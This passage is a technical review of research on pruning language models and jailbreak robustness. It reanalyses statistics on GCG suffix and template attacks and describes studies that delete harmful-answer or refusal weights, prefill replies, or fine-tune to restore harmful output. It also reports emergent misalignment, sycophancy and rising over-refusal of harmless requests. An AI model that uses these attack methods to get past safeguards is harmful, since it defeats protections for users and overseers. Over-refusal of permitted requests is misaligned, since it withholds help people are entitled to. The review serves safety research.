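Hasan and colleagues call the GCG result at 30% sparsity statistically significant, with p = 0.03. Their figure matches a two-sided z-test, which relies on an approximation that is poor for groups of ten. Fisher's exact test avoids the approximation. There were four successes in the twenty attempts on the original model and the 30% model. If those four had been scattered at random, the chance that all of them would land among the original's ten attempts is

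C(10,4) / C(20,4) = 210 / 4,845 ≈ 0.043

That is the one-sided p-value. The two-sided value, which also counts equally extreme results in the other direction, is 0.087. Because the study compared four pruned models with the original, a simple correction multiplies these values by four, to 0.17 and 0.35. Both models faced the same ten requests, so their responses can also be compared request by request. They differed on four requests, always in the pruned model's favour. If each difference were equally likely to favour either model, all four would favour the same model with probability 0.125. Neither the two-sided Fisher test nor this paired comparison is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold, even before correction.

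The pattern across sparsity levels is also hard to explain. Resistance to GCG appears only at 30% sparsity and disappears at 40%. Yet at 30%, the same model resisted the templates less well than the original did. Hasan and colleagues suggest that GCG is a more efficient attack and so takes stronger pruning to counter. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and chance is a simpler explanation.

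In the AdvBench template experiment, refusals rose from 5,699 to 5,706 out of 5,720 prompts, or from 99.63% to 99.76%. The number of prompts not refused fell from 21 to 14, a difference that would arise by chance about 31% of the time. The unpruned model already refused nearly every prompt, so this experiment could hardly have detected a benefit. The total is also puzzling, because ten templates applied to AdvBench's 520 requests should give 5,200 prompts, while 5,720 would fit eleven templates.

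The case for a real improvement therefore rests almost entirely on the original 2,250 prompts.

### The regularisation explanation

Hasan and colleagues argue that mild pruning acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting the quirks of its training data too closely and so helps it handle new data. Jailbreak templates look different from the conversations in safety training, and the researchers think the pruned model applies that training more reliably to these unfamiliar prompts. They offer three kinds of evidence from Llama-2 and linear regression.

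**Attention patterns.** At every token, an attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer) divides a total weight of 1 among that token and the ones before it. Entropy measures how evenly it does so:

H = −Σ_j α_j · log α_j

where α_j is the share that token j receives. With four tokens at 0.25 each, H is 1.39. With one token at 0.97 and three at 0.01, H is 0.17. Pruning lowered Llama-2's average entropy, which means that its attention became more concentrated. The drop levelled off at 20% sparsity. Entropy alone therefore cannot account for the whole curve, since at 30% attention was about as concentrated as at 20% but the model refused less.

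Concentrated attention helps only if it falls on the right words. To test this, Hasan and colleagues defined a ratio called IgnoreJailbreak:

attention from request tokens to request tokens / all attention from request tokens

Both quantities are sums over all prompts, layers and heads. If the words of a harmful request place 30% of their attention on one another and 70% on the surrounding template, the ratio is 0.3. The measured ratio rose with pruning and peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusals did.

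This match is suggestive, but it involves only four sparsity levels in one model, and two unrelated curves could easily peak at the same level. The ratio also describes processing only at the request's tokens. Because tokens attend only backwards, it misses any template text that follows the request. It also doesn't describe processing at the last position, after the template, where the model starts its reply.

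Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured how much attention the harmful request received from that last position, with and without the jailbreak text around it. During a GCG attack on Gemma-2-9B, the median ratio of the two fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3. The same decline occurred in three other models and two other kinds of attack.

The researchers then sharpened attention directly, without deleting any weights. A model uses the softmax function to turn raw attention scores into shares, and first dividing the scores by a number T below 1 widens the differences between them. For example, raw scores of 2 and 1 normally become shares of 73% and 27%, but with T = 0.5 they become 88% and 12%. The test prompts were jailbreaks that had already succeeded, so the starting success rate was 100%. Sharpening reduced it to 28% on Gemma-2, 47% on Llama-3.1, 53% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on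 Mistral. On average, a GPT-4 judge preferred the models' ordinary answers to a reference model's 83.2% of the time before sharpening and 80.7% after.

This makes the attention explanation more plausible, because sharpening was the only change here. The support is limited, first because the prompts had all succeeded before sharpening, so almost any disturbance to the model would lower the success rate. However, Hu and colleagues also ran GCG against the sharpened models themselves and report that the defence held up, mainly on the models that were easier to jailbreak. Second, they also say that sharpening can lower the success rate by fixing the model's attention on the template, so that it misses the harmful request and produces nothing useful. A direct test for Llama-2 would be to soften the pruned model's attention back to its original entropy and check whether the extra refusals disappear.

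Hasan and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the prompts, or how poorly a model predicts their text, under the original Llama-2 and the 20% sparse version. When a bare request had similar perplexity under both models, putting it inside a jailbreak template gave it higher perplexity under the pruned model than under the original. They conclude that the pruned model is better at detecting unnatural prompts.

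Pruning makes a model slightly worse at predicting text, and the rise in perplexity may instead reflect this damage appearing first on unusual text. Perplexity on ordinary Wikipedia text also rose, by about 3%. A model that predicts a prompt poorly also won't necessarily refuse it. The evidence linking perplexity to refusal would be stronger if the prompts with the largest rise in perplexity were also the ones that the pruned model newly refused, but the published analysis compares only the perplexities.

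The Wikipedia figures also bear on the claim that safer models gain more from pruning.

| | Perplexity, unpruned | Perplexity at 20% | Increase | Gain in refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 Chat | 6.943 | 7.158 | 3.1% | largest |
| Vicuna 1.3 | 6.902 | 7.086 | 2.7% | moderate |
| Mistral Instruct v0.2 | 5.938 | 5.941 | 0.05% | none |

Hasan and colleagues attribute Mistral's lack of improvement to its weak safety training. But pruning also seems to have barely changed Mistral, which could explain the result equally well. The three models differ both in their safety training and in how much pruning changed them, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

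A similar problem affects the comparison between layers. Pruning only the attention layers to 20% sparsity gave better resistance to jailbreaks than pruning the feed-forward layers, or all layers, to the same sparsity. But the feed-forward layers hold about twice as many weights as the attention layers, so pruning them to the same sparsity removes about twice as many. Attention pruning may have done better partly because it removed the fewest weights.

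The last evidence comes from linear regression, a much simpler model that predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. Hasan and colleagues generated strongly correlated inputs, fitted the weights on 1,000 examples, deleted 30% of the weights by Wanda score, and compared the prediction error on new data before and after. They repeated this 60 times in each of twelve settings, which varied the number of inputs, how strongly they were correlated, and the random noise in the target.

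Average error fell in eleven settings and rose in one, from 2.50 to 2.56. The improvement was statistically significant in nine of the eleven, but it was tiny. The largest was 2%, from 1.48 to 1.45, and in seven settings it was 0.3% or less. Gains this small give little reason to expect a visible change in how often a language model refuses.

The experiment has a further problem. Hasan and colleagues present it as evidence of better generalisation when the data change, yet they describe generating the test data in exactly the same way as the training data. For ordinary regression with normally distributed inputs, the expected error on new data of the same kind is

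σ² · (1 + d / (n − d − 1))

where σ is the size of the noise and n the number of training examples. With 20 inputs and σ = 0.2, this gives about 0.04. The reported error for the unpruned model is 1.48 or 3.52, depending on the correlation. Either the test data differed from the training data in some way that the description omits, or something went wrong in the calculation. Until that is settled, the regression results are weak support for any account of pruned language models.

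### Other possible explanations

The extra refusals could be real but unrelated to regularisation. Attacks designed for one set of weights may simply transfer poorly to another. *Hardening DNNs against Transfer Attacks during Network Compression using Greedy Adversarial Pruning* (2022) shows this in image classifiers. Pruned networks resisted misleading images made for the unpruned network but remained vulnerable to images made for the pruned networks themselves.

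Poor transfer is a more plausible explanation for resistance to automated suffixes than to role-plays such as KEVIN, whose wording people can reuse across many models. The evidence on suffixes is mixed. Chhabra and Khalili found that suffixes computed in advance worked better on models pruned to 50% sparsity than on the originals, the opposite of what poor transfer would produce. Hasan and colleagues instead used GCG to search for new suffixes against each pruned model. At 20% sparsity, where resistance to the templates peaked, GCG succeeded on 4 of 10 requests, the same number as on the original. We would expect this result if poor transfer explained the resistance, but ten requests are far too few to confirm it.

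Another possible explanation is that pruning weakens instruction following. Most of the templates include elaborate instructions about whom to impersonate and how to write, and a model that fails to follow them might fall back on its usual refusal. None of the benchmarks that Hasan and colleagues used tests this ability directly. Their KEVIN example is slight evidence against this explanation, since the pruned model still began its refusal with "KEVIN:" as the template specified.

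Instruction following does suffer at higher sparsity. When von Rad and colleagues pruned half the weights with Wanda, accuracy on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 28.3% to 20.7% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 30.0% to 25.3% for Qwen-2.5-7B. They also pruned only Llama's attention layers, removing 9.6% of the model's weights, and report that it kept just 28% of its original IFBench score. That result is hard to believe, because the same model kept 73% of its score after losing half of all its weights. If correct, it would strongly support the explanation.

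Finally, the pruned model may have become more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. Llama-2 Chat already tended to refuse too often, and Hasan and colleagues tested no harmless requests inside their templates. If the model refused more of everything, their safety figures would have risen while the model became less useful, and multiple-choice benchmarks would not have shown this.

Two more tests would greatly help distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could put harmless requests into the same ten templates, and they could separately rewrite or re-optimise the attacks for the pruned model.

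| Explanation | Harmless requests in the templates | Attacks rebuilt for the pruned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model notices harmful requests better | It still answers them in the requested role | Most of the gain remains |
| Old attacks transfer poorly | It still answers them in the requested role | The gain disappears |
| Instruction following is weaker | It answers but drops the role or format | The gain shrinks for attacks that need less role-play |
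| The model refuses more of everything | It refuses more of them | Most of the gain remains |

A third useful comparison would be to delete the same number of attention weights at random. If random deletion raised refusals as much as Wanda did, the benefit would come from disturbing the model rather than from Wanda's choice of weights.

### Evidence from newer models

Few studies directly replicate the original experiment. The closest studies of newer models each differ from it in some essential way, such as the sparsity, the pruning method or the kind of prompt.

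The control tests in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) are the nearest match in sparsity. Pruning 20% of the weights with Wanda changed the rate of harmful answers by less than two percentage points, and refusals of ordinary requests by less than one, in Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1, Gemma-2, Mistral and OLMo-2. Some of these models gave so few harmful answers before pruning that they could hardly improve, but Mistral's rate was 43.7% before pruning and 43.3% after. The questions were plainly worded, so these tests would not detect a benefit specific to jailbreak templates, although they would probably detect a large shift towards refusing everything.

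von Rad and colleagues did use jailbreak prompts, but at 50% sparsity. After pruning with Wanda, the resistance score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 87.0 to 91.0, while that of Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 87.0 to 35.0. If Llama's rise is real, over-refusal does not explain it, because the pruned model also handled safe but dangerous-sounding prompts better and refused fewer plainly harmful ones.

Both figures are doubtful, though, because the automatic judge was unreliable on jailbreak responses, especially those with odd spelling or formatting. Three differently compressed versions of Qwen scored exactly 35.00, which looks more like an error than a coincidence. Qwen also scored 81.9 after 2:4 pruning, which does more damage to its general ability. These results don't show whether mild pruning improves resistance to jailbreaks.

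Stronger contrary evidence comes from a different pruning method at similar ratios. In *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested probe pruning, which removes whole input channels (columns of a weight matrix) and chooses them again for each batch of prompts. They used jailbreak-style prompts from the WildJailbreak collection and treated the unpruned model's decisions as correct. The table shows the false acceptance rate, or how often the pruned model accepted requests that the unpruned model refused.

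| Share of channels removed | Llama-2-7B Chat | Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% | 29.0% | 5.8% |
| 30% | 31.3% | 16.9% |

(For Llama-2 at 30%, the paper's text gives 35.3% instead.) So the model that became more resistant under mild Wanda pruning lost many of its refusals under this method at 15%. Both results can be true, since probe pruning removes larger units and prunes the feed-forward layers as well as attention. Patel and colleagues also scored every departure from the original model as an error, so a pruned model got no credit for refusing a harmful request that the original had answered. Still, their results rule out the general claim that removing 15 to 30% of a safety-trained model makes it safer.

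Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, pruned Gemma-1.1, Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 with both Wanda and SparseGPT. They measured ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness, but did not test resistance to jailbreaks. The benchmark suite they used does have a safety section.

In a 2026 review, Huang and colleagues argue, contrary to Hasan's group, that pruning compresses a model's internal representations, so that jailbreak prompts come to resemble legitimate requests and the model refuses fewer of them. The perplexity result at 20% sparsity suggests the opposite, since pruning raised the perplexity Llama-2 assigned to jailbreak templates. Both accounts could hold at different sparsities, if mild pruning makes templates easier to distinguish from legitimate requests and heavier pruning makes them harder to distinguish. Measuring the distance between one model's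 internal representations of harmful and harmless prompts at 10%, 20%, 30% and 50% sparsity would show whether that distance rises and falls with refusals.

In all of these experiments, the weights to remove were chosen for their effect on general ability, so any gain in safety was a side effect. Deleting weights that are responsible for harmful answers has had more consistent results. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, it reduced harmfulness under all five additional kinds of attack tested.

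## Weights that harmful answers depend on

Researchers can also study how a model works by deleting the weights that seem to matter most for one behaviour and seeing which others suffer. Neurologists have similarly studied patients with damage to one part of the brain to learn which mental abilities are separate. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) used this method to study harmful answers. They deleted about 0.0005% of a model's weights, or some 40,000 in a model with 8 billion, which is far too few to make it smaller or faster. The pruned models' answers to jailbreaks were much less harmful, and the models kept most of their general ability. Weights whose deletion has this effect are called harmful-answer weights below.

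### A score with a sign

Magnitude, Wanda and SparseGPT all estimate how much a weight matters, but not whether it makes a given output more or less likely. Some weights make harmful answers more likely, while others, including those behind refusals, make them less likely. Deleting the second kind would weaken the model's safeguards.

The calculation starts from the loss L, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a particular answer. A high loss means an unlikely answer. The gradient ∂L/∂W tells how fast the loss changes as the weight W increases. Deleting a weight changes it by −W, so the loss changes by approximately

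ΔL ≈ −W · ∂L/∂W

Orgad and colleagues use this product without the minus sign and average it over many harmful answers:

I(W) = average of W · ∂L/∂W

A negative score means that deleting the weight should raise the loss on harmful answers, making them less likely, so the weight supports them. A positive score means that the weight suppresses them. Three hypothetical weights illustrate the difference.

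| | Weight | Gradient | Score | Estimated effect of deletion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.020 | Harmful answer less likely |
| B | −0.4 | −0.04 | +0.016 | Harmful answer more likely |
| C | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.0004 | Almost none |

SNIP, the older method behind this score, takes the absolute value. It would rank B just behind A and delete both. The signed score picks out A and leaves B alone. (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use the same product with the sign reversed, so there the weights to delete have high positive scores.)

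Deleting weight A would raise the loss by 0.02, which multiplies the answer's probability by e^(−0.02), or about 0.98. A large effect therefore needs many deletions. The formula treats each weight separately and cannot predict how thousands of deletions will interact, so researchers have to measure the combined effect by testing the pruned model.

To obtain harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal in each model and had it respond to 412 AdvBench requests. They then computed a second score on 412 ordinary instructions and answers, this time with the absolute value, because a change in either direction could disturb ordinary tasks. The weights to delete are the set difference

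S = S_harm(q) − S_ordinary(p)

that is, the top fraction q of weights for harmful answers, except those that are also in the top fraction p for ordinary tasks. For Qwen2.5-14B, q was 0.001% and p was 0.01%. For Llama-3.1-8B, they were 0.004% and 0.07%.

If the deletions came to about 0.0005% of the weights in both models, the subtraction excluded roughly half of Qwen's candidates and most of Llama's from deletion. Many of the weights that harmful answers depend on would then also serve ordinary tasks. The separation between the deleted weights and the most important ordinary ones partly results from the selection rule. The experiment can test whether deleting only the remaining candidates is enough to impair harmful answers.

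### Harmful answers under jailbreaks

The main experiment used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The test requests came from HEx-PHI, a different collection from the one used for scoring, and covered malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. The StrongREJECT classifier rated each response from 0 to 1 for willingness and specificity, so rambling replies received low ratings.

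Orgad and colleagues tried eight jailbreaks. Some change only the prompt, for example by translating the request or adding a suffix found by automated search. Others require control over the model, such as the ability to supply the first words of its reply, delete its refusal weights or fine-tune it. The table shows average harmfulness before and after pruning for five of them. Gaps in the table are cases where the attack did not work well enough on the original model to be worth repeating on the pruned one.

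| Jailbreak | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Encoded request | – | 0.139 → 0.016 | 0.112 → 0.027 |
| Automated suffix search (GCG) | 0.281 → 0.002 | – | – |
| Translation with role-play | 0.238 → 0.001 | 0.150 → 0.001 | 0.337 → 0.002 |
| Prompt with 256 examples of compliance | 0.425 → 0.239 | 0.286 → 0.021 | 0.240 → 0.013 |
| Fine-tuning on harmless data | 0.300 → 0.036 | 0.204 → 0.083 | 0.224 → 0.153 |

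Most of the reductions are large, but harmless fine-tuning brought back much of the 32-billion-parameter model's harmfulness. Llama also remained vulnerable to prompts full of examples. With 16 examples, the pruned version scored 0.245 and the original 0.218.

A harder test combined two attacks by deleting the refusal weights and supplying the start of the reply. The original Llama scored 0.67 for harmfulness and the pruned one 0.35. The smaller pruned Qwen scored 0.13 and the larger 0.46, while their originals had scored about 0.65 under the same attack on AdvBench requests. So pruning removed about half of Llama's harmfulness, most of the smaller Qwen's and perhaps a third of the larger one's.

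The paper also reports reductions above 90% for all three models under this attack. Those figures are for AdvBench, which also supplied the scoring examples, with the best pruning settings found for each permitted loss of utility. The results on HEx-PHI are better evidence of how well the effect generalises.

Some pruned models answered with a garbled warning or repeated a single letter, but broken output cannot explain the whole drop in harmfulness. When the start of the reply was supplied and the model's ability to refuse was left intact, pruning lowered Llama's harmfulness score from 0.55 to 0.04, while its coherence fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. Coherence fell further in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 0.96 to 0.75.

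Most benchmark scores held up, with the largest loss in instruction following. Accuracy on trivia questions fell by four percentage points in both Llama and the smaller Qwen, and the average on common-sense and reading tests fell by five points in Llama and four in Qwen. These losses are modest, but large for the removal of only 40,000 weights. Llama-2-7B lost about as much on a similar set of tests when Sun and colleagues deleted half of its weights with Wanda.

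### Checking that the weights are special

Deleting a few weights at random has almost no effect on a model this large. As a control, Orgad and colleagues deleted the same number of weights from each matrix as before, with similar magnitudes but chosen without regard to the score. Harmfulness and utility both stayed at their original levels.

In another control, the researchers kept the top-ranked harmful-answer weights and deleted the next group in the ranking. Harmfulness fell, but less than when they deleted the top-ranked weights, and the difference grew as the attack got stronger. The difference was modest in Llama. This suggests that weights gradually become less important for harmful answers further down the ranking, with no clear cutoff between harmful-answer weights and the rest.

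To test whether the same procedure would separate any ability this cleanly from others, Orgad and colleagues scored weights on 1,000 trivia answers and deleted those most responsible for factual recall. The ability to write harmful answers declined roughly in step with factual accuracy, so the procedure did not isolate factual recall. This is a demanding comparison, however, because nearly every useful answer draws on facts. Testing a narrower skill, such as writing recipes or legal letters, would better show whether harmful answers are unusually easy to separate.

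Shapira and colleagues later applied the procedure to factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user believes something false. They deleted 1,000 weights from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen2.5-7B. Both models became less sycophantic, even on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, and their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the original models.

By the standards applied to harmful answers, sycophancy would count as separable. But the pruned models also became less willing to accept corrections from experts, reference works and search tools, even when the correction was right. When the researchers repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70 to 85% when they repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples. Standard benchmarks missed the damage because none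 tests whether a model accepts a correction. To support a claim that some weights serve only one behaviour, researchers therefore need to test the useful behaviours most similar to that behaviour.

### Transfer between kinds of harm

Different kinds of harmful answers, such as malware and hate speech, seem to depend on some of the same weights. Orgad and colleagues scored weights on requests from one category, leaving out any that also belonged to a second category, then pruned the selected weights and measured harmfulness in the second. Pruning for any one category substantially reduced harmfulness in all the others. The sets of weights chosen for different categories also overlapped consistently, but they shared almost nothing with the set chosen for trivia.

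So the weights are not divided by topic, but it is less clear what they have in common. Orgad and colleagues describe a unified mechanism for harmfulness, but the weights might instead support something broader, such as continuing to write about subjects that safety training taught the model to avoid.

Responses to harmless questions about money provide some evidence for the broader reading, that the deleted weights serve more than harmful content. Models learn to refuse requests about insider trading and fraud, and ordinary financial advice uses much of the same vocabulary. After pruning, Llama's refusals of harmless financial questions rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered nearly all of them, but the 14-billion-parameter version apologised first in 73% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter version in 46%, which neither had done before pruning.

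The few shared weights that harmful answers depend on are also spread widely through the model. Orgad and colleagues tried to reproduce the full effect by deleting only the chosen weights within a run of consecutive blocks. In Llama, this took 16 of the 32 blocks. In the Qwen models, no run covering half the blocks or fewer was enough. Refusal weights are concentrated in a narrower stretch, and deleting those in five to seven consecutive blocks was enough in every model.

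### The effect of preference training

Pruning reduces harmfulness less in Llama's base version, which has had no chat or safety training. When Orgad and colleagues supplied the start of the reply and let trivia accuracy fall by at most ten points, pruning could reduce the base model's harmfulness by 57%, compared with 95% for the chat version. They suggest that safety training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer weights and separates those weights from the rest, a change they call compression.

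OLMo-3-7B can be studied more closely because its developers released versions from successive stages of training. They used supervised fine-tuning on example answers, then preference training, which makes the better of two answers more likely, and then reinforcement learning. The table gives the largest reduction in harmfulness within the same ten-point limit. Orgad and colleagues ran the second test only on versions trained to follow instructions.

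| Training stage | Start of reply supplied | Refusal weights also deleted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First training | 47% | – |
| Middle stage | 55% | – |
| Long documents | 78% | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Separation improves gradually in the first column. The second column shows that much of the improvement up to supervised fine-tuning came from refusals. Pruning the fine-tuned version raised its refusal rate from 46% to 96%, so most of the benefit disappeared once refusal was disabled. After preference training, pruning could suppress harmful answers even with refusal disabled. The unpruned versions scored between 0.60 and 0.64 with refusal disabled, so different starting points cannot explain the jump after preference training.

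The evidence comes from only one sequence of model versions from one developer. Preference training came with its own data and additional training steps, and either could have mattered more than the method. Orgad and colleagues say identifying the cause would take a more controlled experiment.

Their broader claim, that chat versions separate better than base versions in every family, also does not fit their Qwen figures. Under the same limit, the reduction was 97% for the 14-billion-parameter base model and 96% for its chat version, and 95% and 94% for the 32-billion-parameter pair. The researchers note that the Qwen base models already refuse many requests, which suggests that their first training included examples of refusal. If so, comparing them with the chat versions would be a poor way to measure the effect of safety training, so support for the claim comes mainly from Llama, OLMo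 and Mistral.

Whether this kind of deletion works also depends on model size. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the weights behind harmful answers could not be separated at all from those behind utility, and in the 7-billion version, separating them noticeably reduced utility. Small models like the ones Dhoka and colleagues pruned for phones and laptops are therefore poor candidates for this kind of deletion.

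### Producing, refusing and recognising harm

A model uses knowledge of phishing to write a phishing email, to decline to write one, to explain why it would do damage and to label the request as harmful. Orgad and colleagues deleted the harmful-answer weights and then tested each of these abilities on AdvBench requests. In the rows marked with an asterisk, they supplied the start of the reply to get past refusals.

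| | Llama-3.1-8B, before | After | Qwen2.5-14B, before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1)* | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests refused | 85% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5)* | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| Harmful requests labelled harmful* | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests labelled harmful* | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

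The ability to write harmful answers almost disappeared, while the ability to explain the harm declined only somewhat. The ability to recognize harmful requests declined more than the researchers suggest when they call it largely preserved. Llama still caught every harmful request, but it also labelled about a third of the harmless ones as harmful, so its average accuracy across the two kinds of request fell from 98.5% to 84%.

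Without help at the start of the reply, both pruned models refused nearly every request to explain why something was harmful. Before pruning, Llama refused half of these requests and Qwen refused 1%. A content moderator using such a pruned model would be unable to access much of the knowledge it still had.

Deleting refusal weights had the opposite effect. Llama's refusal rate dropped from 85% to 6% and Qwen's from 100% to 4%, and both models wrote harmful answers fluently. Psychologists call this pattern a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs one ability but spares a second, and damage to another part does the reverse. It is stronger evidence for separate mechanisms than the loss of one ability alone, which could just mean that one task is harder.

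Orgad and colleagues took the refusal weights from the positive end of the same signed ranking, so they selected weights whose deletion should make harmful answers more likely. Pruned models then wrote such answers, which is partly what the selection aimed for. A second set, chosen with the method of Wei and colleagues, gives more independent support. That method scores weights on refusals themselves, and deleting its set had a similar effect on behaviour. It deletes about 2,600 times as many weights, and in Llama its set overlapped with the first by only 0.02%.

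Removing refusal weights also weakened the models' ability to recognize harmful requests and explain why they are harmful, so these abilities are not independent of refusal. In one example, a Qwen model pruned with the second method said a request about pirating software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" was ambiguous.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from weakened refusal, because the model can give harmful advice in reply to an ordinary question. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on insecure code. When they presented the same code as material for a security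 course, most of the effect disappeared, so the code alone could not have caused it.

Orgad and colleagues think compression could explain why bad answers spread from one topic to others. If many kinds of bad answer depend on the same few weights, fine-tuning that strengthens those weights for one topic will affect all of them. They tested this with three sets of training examples: bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

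For each topic, the researchers fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples and had it answer 1,000 further prompts. They used these answers to find the responsible weights, then deleted those weights from the original model before fine-tuning it on the same 5,000 examples. They counted a response to one of eight open-ended questions as emergent misalignment if a judge model found it misaligned, coherent and unrelated to the training topic.

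Pruning substantially reduced harmful responses, in most cases even when the pruned weights had been identified using a different topic. Deleting random weights did not help. In one test question, a user said she had had enough of her husband. A Qwen model trained on bad medical advice suggested stealing from him, while the pruned version with the same training suggested couples therapy.

Pruning limited how far the bad behaviour spread beyond the topic of the fine-tuning. The pruned model had still learned from the fine-tuning, because when the researchers tested it on that topic, it gave bad medical, financial or sports advice about as readily as the unpruned model. Pruning usually reduced utility only slightly, although one Qwen model became noticeably worse at writing code.

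When Orgad and colleagues instead deleted the harmful-answer weights identified in their main experiment, emergent misalignment fell only occasionally and by much less. Complying with a harmful request and volunteering bad advice therefore seem to depend largely on different weights, even if each set is shared across topics.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes broad misalignment after fine-tuning to a model's internal states rather than its weights. It describes a small group of directions in those states that exists before any fine-tuning and acts as a kind of persona. Removing these directions from the internal states throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model without such fine-tuning produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of responses. Removing them from the weight updates instead changed almost nothing,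 and editing the weights after fine-tuning did not remove the tendency toward misalignment.

These results could be compatible, because the weights that Orgad and colleagues deleted before fine-tuning may be the ones that produce the persona directions or act on them. Measuring the directions in a pruned model would show whether pruning weakens them. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* notes that researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects.

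### What deletion leaves open

Deletion experiments show that a behaviour depends on certain weights, but not that those weights are enough to produce it. To test whether they are enough, researchers could strengthen the harmful-answer weights in an intact model, or copy them into a model that cannot write harmful answers, and check whether the model then writes such answers. Adding the persona directions to an untouched model was a test of this kind. Orgad and colleagues did not run an equivalent test on the harmful-answer weights.

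Harmful answers depend only partly on these weights. The combined attack still drew harmful answers from the pruned models, and the models gave more of them after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on thirty harmful examples was enough to restore much of the ability to produce them. In five published pairs of responses from Llama, StrongREJECT scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.81 for the fine-tuned pruned model and from 0.36 to 0.95 for the fine-tuned original.

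Orgad and colleagues argue that these scores exaggerate the recovery, since the pruned model often reproduced the form of a harmful answer without its substance. When asked for a tool that generates fake reviews, the original model gave a full list of technical features, while the pruned model gave only a name and a one-sentence description. StrongREJECT scored the original's answer 0.95 and the pruned model's 0.81. A second judge rated how useful each response would be to a malicious person. The original models received a median of 9 out of 10, and the pruned models received a larger share of low scores. The pruned models' answers were less useful, but this offers little protection, because someone with access to the weights could easily use more than thirty examples, which is very little data. The researchers present the deletions as a way to study models, not as a safeguard ready for use.

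### Pruning "unsafe tickets"

In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, Si, Li and colleagues (2026) aim to develop a practical safeguard. The title refers to the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains small subnetworks that could match its performance if trained alone. Si and colleagues propose that some subnetworks cause unsafe answers and that deleting them makes the model safer.

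Their method compares how a model behaves while writing safe and unsafe responses. They sent it a range of prompts, sorted the responses with the classifier Llama Guard 4, and selected 32 varied examples of each kind. They then computed Wanda scores on the response tokens only, leaving out the prompts, and divided one score by the other:

R = S_unsafe / (S_safe + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. The weight's size is a factor in both Wanda scores and nearly cancels:

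R ≈ (input strength in unsafe responses) / (input strength in safe responses)

In effect, the method ranks a matrix's inputs, because all but the smallest weights attached to one input get almost the same score. The ratio also has no sign, so the method treats an input the same way whether it is more active in unsafe responses because it helps produce them or because it works against them. But the method needs no gradients, and its fastest version took under eight minutes and 18 GB of memory for a model with 7 billion weights.

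Each pruning step deletes 10% of the weights in one matrix and then recomputes the scores. This repeats until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone, thousands of times as many as Orgad and colleagues deleted. A greedy version always prunes the highest-scoring matrix. A slower version, beam search, keeps five alternatives at each step and favours those that make unsafe answers unlikely while keeping safe ones likely. The table gives results for beam search, with another language model rating utility from 1 to 10.

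| | Unsafe responses | Over-refusal | Utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 22.8% → 1.2% | 22.7% → 46.0% | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 20.7% → 3.8% | 21.0% → 41.0% | 8.13 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12 billion) | 24.2% → 4.3% | 17.7% → 25.3% | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23 billion) | 15.8% → 3.8% | 16.3% → 24.3% | 8.90 → 8.06 |
| Gemma-7B | 5.7% → 1.0% | 42.5% → 65.0% | 7.35 → 6.48 |
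| Qwen1.5-7B | 8.0% → 0.7% | 40.2% → 43.0% | 7.40 → 6.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, retrained | 20.2% → 3.7% | 43.0% → 24.3% | 8.61 → 7.13 |

Unsafe responses and utility both fell in every model. Over-refusal rose in all but one, a Llama-3 variant in which further fine-tuning had damaged the safety training. The choice of matrices mattered for Mistral-7B. Deleting 3% evenly across the model in one pass left 11.2% of responses unsafe and cut utility to 2.70.

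Mistral-7B's refusal rate rose from 55.7% to 93.2% on harmful requests and from 22.7% to 46.0% on harmless but suspicious-looking ones. The gap between the two rates widened from 33 to 47 percentage points, so the model did not simply become more likely to refuse everything. Refusing nearly half of the harmless requests would still frustrate many users.

Si and colleagues also found that pruning changed how the model began its responses, making the first token of an unsafe response less likely and standard refusal phrases more likely. Four automated jailbreaks succeeded between 46% and 54% of the time against the original model, and between 1% and 22% of the time after pruning.

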